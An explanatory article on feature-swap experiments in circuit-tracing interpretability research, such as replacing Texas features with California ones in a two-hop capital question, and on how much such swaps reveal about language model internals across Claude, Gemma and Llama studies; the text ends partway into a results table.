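# Swapping one concept's features for another's in circuit-tracing studies

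## How a feature swap works and how to judge one

Circuit tracing is a method for working out the steps inside a language model that lead from a particular prompt to a particular next word. It produces a graph whose nodes mostly stand for concepts active in the model and whose arrows show how the nodes influence one another. The graph is a hypothesis, and a feature swap is one of the more demanding ways to test it. Researchers replace one concept with another while the model is running, then check whether the model gives the answer they would expect from the graph. In the best-known case, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the concept of Texas inside the model with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

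Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set the pattern with two papers published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

### From neurons to graphs

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce one new token at a time. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which is its internal state at that point. A series of layers adds to these numbers. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use neurons to process information within each position. Most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, which makes them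 hard to interpret even though they are the obvious parts to study. The common explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a learned unit that often stands for a recognisable concept, such as "Texas". To find features, researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers while using few units at a time. Each feature has an activation, which is zero on most text, and a direction, the vector it adds to the MLP output in proportion to its activation. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of the Anthropic papers, a feature takes its input at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one, with a separate direction for each. In the simpler per-layer transcoder, a feature writes only to its own layer. The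 largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues put its normalised reconstruction error at 21.7 per cent, so it fails to reproduce a good deal of the MLP output. People name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active and judging what those texts have in common.

Replacing the MLP neurons with the features gives a replacement model, which only roughly copies the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded very easy ones. To match the original on a single prompt, researchers therefore add error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and position. They also take the attention patterns (which earlier positions the model draws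 on, and how heavily) and some scaling factors from the original model's run and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that it reaches the output in the same way.

Both repairs limit what a graph can explain. Nobody can interpret an error node, so when most of the influence comes from error nodes, it can't be traced further. Because attention is fixed, a graph can show what information moved from one position to another but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Ameisen and colleagues got a graph that left out the interesting part, how the model identified 1945 as the right option, because that step happened in attention.

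With attention frozen, one feature's influence on another is linear, equal to the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. An attribution graph records these influences as arrows for one prompt, running from the prompt's tokens through the active features and error nodes to the candidate next tokens. The input to any feature is the sum of the arrows arriving at it. Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes the graph. By default, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers gather features with related meanings and roles into supernodes, which they treat as single nodes. In a prompt about an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three separate features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered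 for the acronym, so the three became one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step but found no method that covered the range of groupings they needed. Researchers do the grouping by hand, which accounts for some of the neatness of the published diagrams.

### The swap, step by step

In an invented example, a model completes the prompt "The currency of the country containing Lyon is" with "euro". This is a two-hop question because the answer depends on an intermediate fact that the prompt leaves unstated, that Lyon is in France. Suppose the attribution graph shows Lyon features activating France features, which combine with "currency" features to promote "euro". The swap then replaces the source concept, France, with a target concept, here Japan.

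The researchers first trace the original prompt and mark the France supernode. They then trace the same prompt with Osaka in place of Lyon to find out which features stand for Japan there and how active they are. Next, they run the Lyon prompt again and, in a single forward pass (one run of the model from prompt to next token), inhibit the France features and inject the Japan features. Inhibiting a feature means setting it to zero or to a negative multiple of its original activation, and injecting one means activating it when the prompt did not. The researchers must choose the token positions, layers and strengths for both changes, and then read the output. They intervene in the original model because a change in the replacement model would only test the replacement model.

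Strength here means the multiple of a reference activation to which the experimenter sets a feature. For source features, the reference is normally their activation on the original prompt, so a strength of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0 switches them off, and −1 reverses the sign of their activation. For target features, the reference is usually their activation on the parallel prompt.

Because each feature adds its direction in proportion to its activation, the change that a swap makes to the MLP output at a given layer is a plain sum:

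Δ = Σ (new activation − old activation) × direction

The sum runs over all the features in both groups. Write *a* for a source feature's activation on the original prompt, *r* for a target feature's activation on the parallel prompt, *d* for a feature's direction at that layer, and *s* and *t* for the two strengths. If the target features were silent to begin with, the sum becomes

Δ = Σ over source features (*s* − 1) · *a* · *d* + Σ over target features *t* · *r* · *d*

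In a toy example with invented numbers, the internal state has two entries, the scores for "euro" and "yen" in that order. A third candidate, "dollar", has a fixed score of 4. One France feature has activation 4 and direction (1, 0), so it contributes (4, 0). The rest of the model, including a shortcut from Lyon straight to "euro", contributes (2, 1). The state is therefore (6, 1), and "euro" has the highest score.

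Inhibiting France at strength 0 changes the state by (0 − 4) × (1, 0) = (−4, 0). That leaves (2, 1), and "dollar" has the highest score, 4. The swap instead sets France to strength −1, which changes the state by (−8, 0), and adds a Japan feature. This feature has direction (0, 1) and had activation 2 on the Osaka prompt, so at strength 1 it contributes (0, 2). The state becomes (−2, 3), and "dollar" still scores highest, but only narrowly. At strength 2 the Japan feature contributes (0, 4), the state is (−2, 5), and the answer is "yen".

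The toy example leaves out the later layers, through which a real swap has to work, but it already shows the problem with high strength. At strength 10, "yen" would win by 21 to 4. It would also win at that strength if the supposed Japan feature happened to point slightly towards "yen" but played no part in how the model normally finds currencies.

When a feature writes to many layers, adding its vectors one layer at a time as the model runs may count part of the effect twice, because the change at an early layer may already produce part of the change at a later one. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They compute the altered MLP outputs once, hold the MLP layers at those values up to a chosen intervention layer, and let the model compute the layers after it, with attention patterns still fixed. This prevents knock-on effects within the held range. The alternative,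 iterative patching, recomputes the features in that range, which allows knock-on effects but also lets errors cascade.

### What a successful swap is worth

Inhibition alone is a fairly weak test. If researchers suppress the France features and the model stops answering "euro", the features mattered somehow, but many other kinds of damage would also spoil the answer. In a swap, researchers predict one particular new word out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A swap also tests whether the parts combine as the circuit diagram shows. The word most closely tied to Japan is arguably "Tokyo", so a model that simply produced the nearest association would answer "Tokyo". To produce "yen", the injected Japan features have to work together with the "currency" features, which the original prompt activated and the researchers left unchanged. The choice of features therefore matters a great deal,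 because injecting features that only promote the word "yen" would also produce "yen" but wouldn't be evidence of an intermediate step.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to pin down. The cases they published are the ones that worked, which they call existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The successful swaps in that paper therefore don't show how often the method works, let alone how often it would work across language models in general.

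However, Ameisen and colleagues named the features and fixed the supernodes before they measured the effects of the perturbations, so they could not regroup features afterwards to suit the result. They had more freedom in other choices. They describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc and guided by what worked. Inhibition often needed negative multiples to change the output meaningfully, and injected features often needed activations well above their typical range. They also typically tried a series of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They explain the high strengths by saying that an intervention catches only part of a mechanism. This is plausible, and the acronym prompt gives it some support. Suppressing the "say _A" supernode at strength −1 did little, while −5 had a clear effect. That supernode held only one feature, while the comparable "say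 D_" supernode held six, so it may have captured only part of the mechanism. Still, an experimenter who is free to raise the strength and pick the layer has more than one chance to get the expected result.

Evidence about the intermediate features needs even more care, because constrained patching guarantees some of it. When researchers suppress one feature, the next feature along the arrow is almost guaranteed to fall, because its change comes from the same linear sum they used to compute the arrow. Only effects further down the chain can fail to appear, either because mechanisms missing from the graph mask them or because the multi-step path never existed in the original model. This is why Lindsey and colleagues regard the model's actual output as the most important validation.

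Broader checks suggest that short chains are more reliable than long ones. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's influence score for a pair of features and the measured effect of one on the other. They also perturbed the patched-up replacement model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew substantially over the following layers.

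Five questions bring out how much a given swap supports the graph behind it.

1. Did the output become the predicted one? In the toy case a change from "euro" to "dollar" would be a failed swap, however thoroughly it removed "euro". It also matters whether the predicted word came out on top or only gained some probability.

2. Did the intermediate features move as drawn? After the change from France to Japan, features that promote "yen" should rise and the general "currency" features should stay about where they were. The informative movements are those beyond the intervention layer.

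3. How far from natural strength was the swap? The mildest version sets the source features to zero and the target features to the values they had on the parallel prompt. The further an experiment goes beyond this, the weaker the inference to what the model does undisturbed. Strengths from different studies are comparable only if the reference activations are, and often they aren't.

4. Were there controls and many prompts? The most useful control is a matched random one, the same intervention made with equally many unrelated features from the same layers, as in a later series of 2,450 state swaps in Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. Without it, a large push of any kind might explain the change. Numbers matter because an attribution graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint account of replications by five organisations, compare it to an execution trace, the log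 of one run of a program, which is a different thing from the general algorithm.

5. Did it recur in other models? A result from one model and one transcoder may be a peculiarity of either, and outsiders cannot rerun an experiment on the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For open models they can use circuit-tracer, a library that Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced in May 2025 and that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, with iterative patching as the default and constrained patching as an option. Neuronpedia, a website linked to the library, lets people trace and annotate the same kind of graph without writing code.

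## Texas replaced by California in a two-hop capital question

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", with 98 per cent probability. The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from a near-identical sentence in its training data, without using Texas at all. Lindsey and colleagues, who chose this prompt to introduce their method, concluded that the model does identify Texas as an intermediate step but also has a shortcut that skips it.

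### The graph and its shortcut

The simplified graph has two branches that meet near the output. In one, features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the names of capital cities in general more likely. Texas and "say a capital" then jointly promote "Austin", both directly and by activating a "say Austin" group. The graph also has a shortcut, an arrow from Dallas to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas.

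No single feature in the Texas supernode represents Texas as a whole. Each responds to a narrower Texan subject, and Lindsey and colleagues grouped them because together they function as "Texas" on this prompt. They excluded features specific to Dallas or Austin. One feature in the "say Austin" group is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, so its subject alone could qualify it as a Texas feature. They placed it with the output features because the word it promotes most strongly is "Austin". Separating the intermediate step from the answer is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and the quality of a swap depends on that judgement.

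The shortcut could come from a memorised sentence or from a plain association between Dallas and Austin, which often appear together in text. Either way, part of the support for "Austin" doesn't depend on the model identifying the state.

### Inhibiting one step at a time

Before swapping any features, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each supernode separately at a strength of −2 relative to each feature's activation on the Dallas prompt. Inhibiting Dallas turned off the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" at 88 per cent of its normal activation. The model still named state capitals, but the wrong ones, with a probability of 34 per cent for Albany and 33 per cent for Sacramento.

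Inhibiting the "capital" features disrupted the other branch. The "say a capital" and "say Austin" features fell to 5 per cent of normal or less, while the Texas features stayed largely unchanged. The most likely next word became "Texas", with a probability of 66 per cent. Inhibiting "say a capital" had much the same result, with "Texas" at 76 per cent. One would expect this if the model had already identified the state and had lost only the step from a state to its capital.

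The paper's text does not discuss two further results, which, judging by the plotted activations, come from inhibiting Texas and "state". Inhibiting "state" did little. "Austin" kept a probability of 91 per cent, which fits a graph in which "state" only assists Dallas. Inhibiting Texas cut the activation of "say Austin" to 21 per cent of normal and left "Austin" with a probability of 6 per cent, but no other capital took its place. The most likely continuation had a probability of 11 per cent, and words such as "located" and "not" were close behind.

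The Texas result is less clear than the Dallas one. If the state-to-capital step were still running without a state as input, the model should have output another capital, as it did when Dallas was the target. One possible reason it didn't is that the −2 intervention goes beyond removing Texas and pushes the model's internal state away from it while the Dallas features are still fully active, a combination that ordinary text would seldom produce.

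### Five places put in for Texas

To find features for another state, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The graph had the same shape, with California features in place of the Texas ones and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with the California features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with another state, a Canadian province, a country and the Byzantine Empire, each time taking the features from a parallel prompt about a city there.

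Lindsey and colleagues held the Texas features at −2 in all five swaps. The strengths in the table apply to the injected features and are presumably multiples of their activations on the parallel prompt.

| Concept put in | City in the parallel prompt | Injection strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | +2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | +2 | Atlanta | 78% |
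| British Columbia | Vancouver | +8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | +8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | +8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The predicted word was the top answer in every swap. The famous California swap is arguably not the most convincing, because Sacramento already had a probability of 33 per cent when the researchers only inhibited Dallas. It seems to be one of this model's default answers when it has to name a state capital but has not identified the state. The rise from 33 to 97 per cent still needs explaining, but Atlanta, Victoria, Beijing and Constantinople, the answers in the other swaps, were not among the leading answers in any of the inhibition runs.

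Victoria is probably the best evidence that the model was still naming capitals and not just cities it associates with each place. British Columbia's best-known city is Vancouver, which was also the city in the parallel prompt, so association alone should have produced "Vancouver". Similarly, association with California should have produced "Los Angeles" instead of "Sacramento". Atlanta, Beijing and Constantinople are weaker evidence because each is both the capital and the most obvious city to name. The five cases also act as controls for one another, since a large but meaningless change to the features would not produce five different capitals, each matching the substituted place.

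The other features mostly responded as expected. "Say Austin" fell to zero in four of the swaps and to 18 per cent of normal in the Byzantine one, while the Dallas, "state" and "capital" features stayed within 2 per cent of normal. The graph has no arrow from Texas to the "say a capital" group, so that group should also have stayed near normal. It roughly did with California (91 per cent) and British Columbia (108 per cent), but it fell to 78 per cent with Georgia, 65 per cent with the Byzantine Empire and 59 per cent with China. Some injections evidently disturbed a part of the circuit that they should not have affected.

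All three places that are not US states needed a strength of 8 rather than 2. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may "fit" less naturally into a circuit that the prompt has set up for a state. This is reasonable, since the prompt still contains the word "state". Another possible explanation is that the researchers found only some of the features for China, or that those features were only weakly active on the Shanghai prompt. Strength is a multiple, so in either case they would have had to multiply by more to get the same effect. With five cases and two strengths, it's hard to choose between these explanations.

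### Why the swap cannot measure the shortcut

The swaps rule out the simplest form of the memorisation hypothesis, that the model had only stored a sentence ending in "Austin". If it had, replacing Texas with another state partway through its processing would not produce that state's capital. It does, because the later steps use whichever state is represented at that point.

The swap alone doesn't rule out memorisation. The model can also answer simpler questions such as "the capital of California is", so it must have some means of getting from a state to its capital, and injecting California might activate that mechanism on a prompt that doesn't normally use it. But when the researchers suppressed the Texas features, "Austin" fell from 98 to 6 per cent, which would be odd if the model weren't using them. The two results are stronger together because the inhibition is evidence that the model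 uses the Texas step on this prompt, and the swap is evidence of what that step contains.

A successful swap doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes through the Texas features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" normally scores 10 in two models. The Texas features supply 8 points and the shortcut 2 in the first model, while they supply 3 and 7 in the second. Setting the Texas features to −2 times their normal strength changes their contribution from 8 to −16 in the first model, leaving "Austin" at −14, and from 3 to −6 in the second, leaving it at 1. If the injected California features give "Sacramento" 8 points, it wins in both models, even though Texas normally supplies 80 per cent of the "Austin" score in the first and 30 per cent in the second.

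Setting the Texas features to exactly zero would distinguish these two models, because "Austin" would keep 2 points in one and 7 in the other. In a real model, this would give only a rough measure, because the supernode may not contain every Texas feature and later layers can respond to the change. A cleaner experiment would block the direct influence of Dallas on "say Austin" and leave the Texas features unchanged. Inhibiting Dallas doesn't do this, because Dallas feeds both routes.

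With the Texas supernode at −2, "say Austin" still had 21 per cent of its normal activation, so something else was supporting it. The shortcut is an obvious candidate, but so are the untouched "say a capital" features and any Texas features that the researchers missed. Lindsey and colleagues claim only that two-step reasoning coexists with shortcut reasoning here, and the evidence supports that claim but not the stronger one that the model answers only by way of Texas.

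### The same question in open models

Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in the open model Gemma-2-2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. They took features from the Dallas and Oakland prompts and intervened at the Dallas position, using constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. They set the Texas features to −4 times their activation and the California features to 10 times their "original value", which must mean the value on the Oakland prompt, because the California features are inactive on the Dallas prompt.

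Before the intervention, "Austin" was the top answer at 44 per cent. Afterwards, "Sacramento" was top at 30 per cent, followed by "San" at 11 and "Austin" at 9. The answer changed as predicted, but by a smaller margin than in Claude 3.5 Haiku and at higher intervention strengths than the California swap needed there. "San" could be the start of San Francisco or San Diego, which would mean that the injection partly promoted Californian cities in general, but it could also be the start of San Antonio, in Texas. This demonstration used only one pair of states. A later study ran 2,450 swaps in the same model and is a much better guide to how often the method works.

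Neuronpedia added interventions to its graph pages in August 2025, and Lin (2025) demonstrated them on the Dallas prompt in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, also using Gemma-2-2B. Negative steering of the "capital" supernode made the model answer "Texas", as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Negative steering of the Texas supernode made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York, although nothing in the intervention points to New York. With the state suppressed and the request for a capital intact, the model seems to default to Albany, which was also the top answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku with Dallas inhibited.

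Lin also injected a California feature into the Dallas prompt and got "Sacramento". Lin advises users to look for such features in the later layers. This is practical for changing an answer but makes the test weaker, because later features are more likely to promote the answer word directly. Lin calls the inhibition results pretty strong evidence for the circuit, though not proof. They are single runs without success rates or controls, so they are better taken as illustrations.

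*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent check because it doesn't use transcoders. It traces circuits through the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons as too mixed in meaning. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the output of the MLP layer. With a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, these neuron-activation circuits were about as compact as circuits built from learned features.

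Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions in the style of the Dallas one and put them to the chat version of the model. Tracing the Dallas question gave 257 neurons with high scores. From these they picked 23 by hand whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, "state", "capital", Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same groups, a match they call striking because the model and the kind of unit are different. It is less striking because they knew the six groups in advance, and picking 23 neurons out of 257 left them plenty of room to find neurons that fit. The Texas group also has only two neurons, and "say Austin" oddly includes one described as responding to words that end in "un".

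The interventions are better evidence than the grouping. Arora and colleagues took each neuron's activation on the same prompt and multiplied it by a factor between −4 and 4, one group at a time. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Intervening on any group except "state" changed the top answer, and "state" also had little effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They then varied the activation of the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron from zero to twice its normal level on all 50 questions. In a majority of them, changing this one neuron was enough to flip the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". These are mild strengths by the standards of this literature, and the result covers a set of questions rather than one. Because the units are the model's own neurons, the effect can't be an artifact of a transcoder. However,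 the researchers only scaled activations up and down and did not swap in another state for Texas.

In a notebook from April 2026, one person used circuit-tracer to try the swap on a different relation, exchanging features for the United Kingdom and India in Gemma-2-2B. The prompt was "Paris:EUR :: Tokyo:JPY :: Manchester:", which the model normally completes with GBP, the code for the pound. The experimenter found three UK features and four India features in the graphs for Manchester and Mumbai, and checked that each group was active on six cities in its own country and inactive on the other country's six. With the UK features set to −2 and the India features set to twice their activation on the Mumbai prompt, the model output INR, the code for the Indian rupee, for the British cities. The reverse swap produced GBP for the Indian cities.

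The experimenter ran the swap in both directions over twelve cities, which is more than most demonstrations do. Negating a country's features without injecting anything gave US dollars or euros, so the rupee did come from the India features. However, all seven features are in layers 18 to 23 of a 26-layer model, and the experimenter chose them by their automatic labels at the last position of the prompt. The experiment can't show whether they represent India or are close to a "say INR" group. Swaps with less prominent countries failed in early tests, perhaps because the transcoder has no clear features for them.

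### Unspoken steps in newer Claude models

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers studied unspoken intermediate steps again in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), this time using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead of transcoders and attribution graphs. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they computed a vector at each layer that captures how the internal state at that layer makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. The lens is named after the matrix of derivatives that it averages.

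Their swap exchanges two of these vectors. Let *h* be the model's internal state at one position and layer, *V* the pair of vectors for the source and target words, and *c* the amounts of the two vectors in *h*. The new state is

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

where σ switches the two amounts round. If the state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it afterwards contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays as it was. The experimenter has no strength to tune in the basic version, because the target simply takes over the amount that the source had. This avoids the main weakness of the +8 and +10 injections.

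On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues then ran 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the true intermediate for a target drawn at random from the same category. The answer that matched the target ranked first in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The Dallas study does not provide success rates over a set of prompts. However, these rates don't validate any attribution graph, because no graph was used to choose the vectors.

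The researchers also tested whether the vector for the intermediate might already contain some of the answer, an objection that applies equally to Texas and California. For example, the vector for "ant" might also partly encode "6", its number of legs. If so, swapping the intermediates should take effect at the same depth in the model as swapping the answers. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number of legs.

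A failed swap is harder to interpret. The model may have reached the answer by a shortcut that never needed the intermediate, or the vector may have missed part of how the model represents it. Gurnee and colleagues tested the second possibility by building a representation of each intermediate from the model's average internal state on other prompts that imply it. They split this representation into a part made up of J-lens vectors, which accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-lens part redirected the answer in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-lens part at its normal values, the answer changed as intended in only 6 per cent. The vectors therefore seem to capture most of the representation's causal effect on the answer, at least in cases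 where a swap works.

The same paper tests whether one intermediate can serve several questions. The researchers replaced the concept "France" with "China" on prompts that asked for the capital, the language and the continent, and the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, adds the currency, which became the yuan. The source concept is in the prompt itself, so this is not a two-hop question, but the result shows that different later steps use the same replaced concept. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the success rate was lower, at 76 of 192 swaps, or 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the source concept was only weakly present before the swap. Countries did best and number words worst, either because the model handles small numbers differently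 or because the vectors for number words don't match the way it represents them.

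## State swaps repeated over 2,450 pairs in Gemma-2-2B

The swap of Texas for California and its repetitions in open models each covered only a few places, so they can't show how often such a swap works. Testing every pair of US states requires a labelled graph for each state, and labelling one by hand takes an experienced person about two hours. The first version of Birardi's *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automated the labelling and tested it on five prompts, without intervening in the model. A post about this version, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, announced a run over all the states and a series of causal tests. In June 2026, Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reported the results, which covered 44,596 swaps in four subject areas (the conference abstract gives 45,596).

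At least one of several versions of the swap produced the target state's capital for 72.8 per cent of the 2,450 state pairs. The version that replaces only the state features, which tests the two-hop graph most directly, worked for 24.1 per cent.

### Grouping features by their responses

All the experiments use the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B and a public CLT. The prompts ask for the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book featuring a character, the founder of the company that makes a product, or the first name of the painter of a picture. Each question has an input, an unstated intermediate and an answer, such as Dallas, Texas and Austin. Each item is paired with every other item in its domain, in both directions, so the 50 states give 2,450 pairs, the 10 characters 90, the 12 products 132 and the 10 paintings 90.

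The program starts from the attribution graph for a prompt and keeps the features that account for 95 per cent of the influence, usually between 200 and 700. A separate language model then writes four or five probe prompts, short sentences that resemble the original in form and mention the concepts the researchers expect to find. For Wilmington, Delaware, the probes included "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware". The program records how active each feature is on every token of every probe, then uses fixed rules to sort the features by their activation patterns.

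A feature that peaks on the same word in nearly every probe, such as "iPhone", counts as a detector for that word. A feature that peaks on function words like "is" or "of", and sits in layer 7 or later, counts as an output feature. The program names it after the nearest content word within seven tokens, so a feature that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" becomes "Say (Austin)". Features that are active across a whole sentence count as relationship features. To measure the spread, the program calculates the following for each probe and takes the median:

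sparsity = (peak activation − mean activation) / peak activation

A feature with a peak of 10 and a mean of 1 scores 0.9. One with a peak of 10 and a mean of 7 scores 0.3, which is below the 0.45 cut-off, so it counts as a relationship feature. Most of the rest are concept features, such as one that responds to "Hopper", "painter" and the title *Nighthawks*. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

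Birardi and Paulo chose the thresholds by hand on a few pilot graphs and froze them before the main run. Moving any of the four main thresholds by 10 per cent changed the category of at most 1.5 per cent of features. They did not measure how such a change would affect the swaps.

### How a swap runs and what counts as a hit

By default, the researchers set the source features to −2 times their activation and the target features to 20 times theirs. The target activations presumably come from the target's own prompt, since many of those features would be inactive on the source prompt. The inhibition is the same as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, but 20 is well above the strengths of 2 and 10 in the earlier California swaps. Attention can change in response to the intervention, although it is held fixed in the graphs. In one successful swap from Indiana to Minnesota, the prompt was about the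 state containing Fort Wayne, and the model's answer changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St. Paul".

The model writes ten tokens, and a swap roughly counts as a hit if the first piece of the target's name appears anywhere among them. An appendix describes a looser rule, which also accepts any distinctive word of the name, such as "Harper" for Nelle Harper Lee. Birardi and Paulo adopted this rule after reading outputs that a stricter one had rejected and finding most of them correct. The rule is reasonable, but it is more lenient than the test in the Dallas studies, which looked only at the next word. In a swap from Colorado to Michigan that Birardi and Paulo present as a success, "Lansing" became the most likely prediction only a few tokens into the continuation, and its probability peaked at about 25 per cent.

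The looser rule also counts a swap to Oklahoma as successful when the model merely repeats the state's name, because "Oklahoma" is a word of "Oklahoma City". Only 49 of the 2,450 pairs have Oklahoma as their target, so this changes the overall rate by at most 2 percentage points.

### One success rate, many attempts

Each domain has three groups of features to exchange, which makes seven possible combinations. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each combination produced a hit at the default strengths, followed by the rates for the best attempt on each pair. A dash means there is no published figure.

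| Features exchanged | States | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only (city, character, product, painting) | 8.3 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Intermediate only (state, book, company, painter) | 24.1 | 63.3 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Answer only (capital, author, founder, first name) | 19.8 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Intermediate and answer | 43.6 | 66.7 | 34.1 | 1.1 |
| Input and intermediate | 15.8 | 15.6 | 2.3 | – |
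| Input and answer | 15.9 | 4.4 | 3.8 | – |
| All three | 31.5 | 5.6 | 23.5 | 3.3 |
| Best combination for each pair | 69.8 | 76.7 | 41.7 | 13.3 |
| Best combination, with a search over strengths | 72.8 | 77.8 | 41.7 | 18.9 |

The 72.8 per cent figure is the share of state pairs for which at least one swap worked. Most of it comes from choosing among seven feature combinations for each pair. All seven failed on 740 pairs, and searching over other strengths rescued 74 of those. The best single combination, state and capital features together, succeeded on 43.6 per cent of pairs. The 72.8 per cent figure is a sensible way to check whether the labels lead to useful features, but it overstates how reliably any one swap works.

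The state-only row is the direct test of the two-hop claim, because the model still has to look up the new capital itself. The capital group includes features such as "Say (Austin)", so amplifying them twentyfold partly pushes the model directly towards the answer. The rise from 24.1 to 43.6 per cent when the capital features are added to the state features is therefore not extra evidence for an intermediate step.

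The 24.1 per cent rate is much lower than the 54 to 70 per cent that Gurnee and colleagues reported for swapping the intermediate alone in newer Claude models, though the model, the method and the definition of success all differ. The rate probably understates what state features can do, because a strength of 20 was too high for many pairs. Many of the misses were also close. At its best point in the continuation, the target capital ranked on average between second and third among the fifty capitals, compared with ninth when the researchers used random features. A "state" group may also contain features that carry some information about the capital, so even this row may not fully isolate the effect of the state features.

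Swapping book features alone succeeded on 63.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 10.0 per cent for author features, so most of the effect here came from the intermediate concept, the book. However, the author is probably the name most closely tied to a book, so a simple association could produce it. This is less of a concern with state capitals.

The city row is harder to reconcile with the graph. If Dallas leads to Texas and Texas to Austin, swapping in another city should produce that city's state and capital, but this worked for only 8.3 per cent of pairs. Adding city features to the state and capital features also lowered the success rate, from 43.6 to 31.5 per cent, and adding character features in the books domain lowered it from 66.7 to 5.6 per cent. Birardi and Paulo suggest that input features encode what the model reads and not what it should produce, which describes the pattern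 more than it explains it. The original city is still in the prompt, and the model can keep drawing on it because attention is not frozen, which may be part of the reason.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, looked for the intermediate differently, by having GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, group the features in 100 graphs from Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders. The graphs were for two-hop capital questions, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 of them, one group represented the right state or country. Setting that group to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling it raised the probability.

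These mild interventions support the view that the intermediate matters on most such prompts. However, Patel and colleagues did not swap in another state. GPT-5 mini was also given the prompt and the model's top answers while grouping, so it could tell which state to look for. Their set also includes questions the model got wrong. Some of the failed swaps in the larger study may likewise have targeted a capital that Gemma does not reliably know.

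### Random and influential features as controls

Birardi and Paulo ran two controls. For the matched random control, they drew features from outside all the labelled groups, three times for each pair, and counted the best draw.

The influence-matched control tests whether the labelled features outperform others simply because they have more influence in the graph. The researchers ranked all the features in each graph by influence and took them from the top until their combined influence reached that of the best labelled swap. This usually takes fewer features than a labelled swap. In the Dallas graph, for example, the top 21 features have slightly more influence than the roughly 96 in an average labelled swap.

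The next table gives hit rates in per cent, all after a search over strengths.

| Features exchanged | States | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
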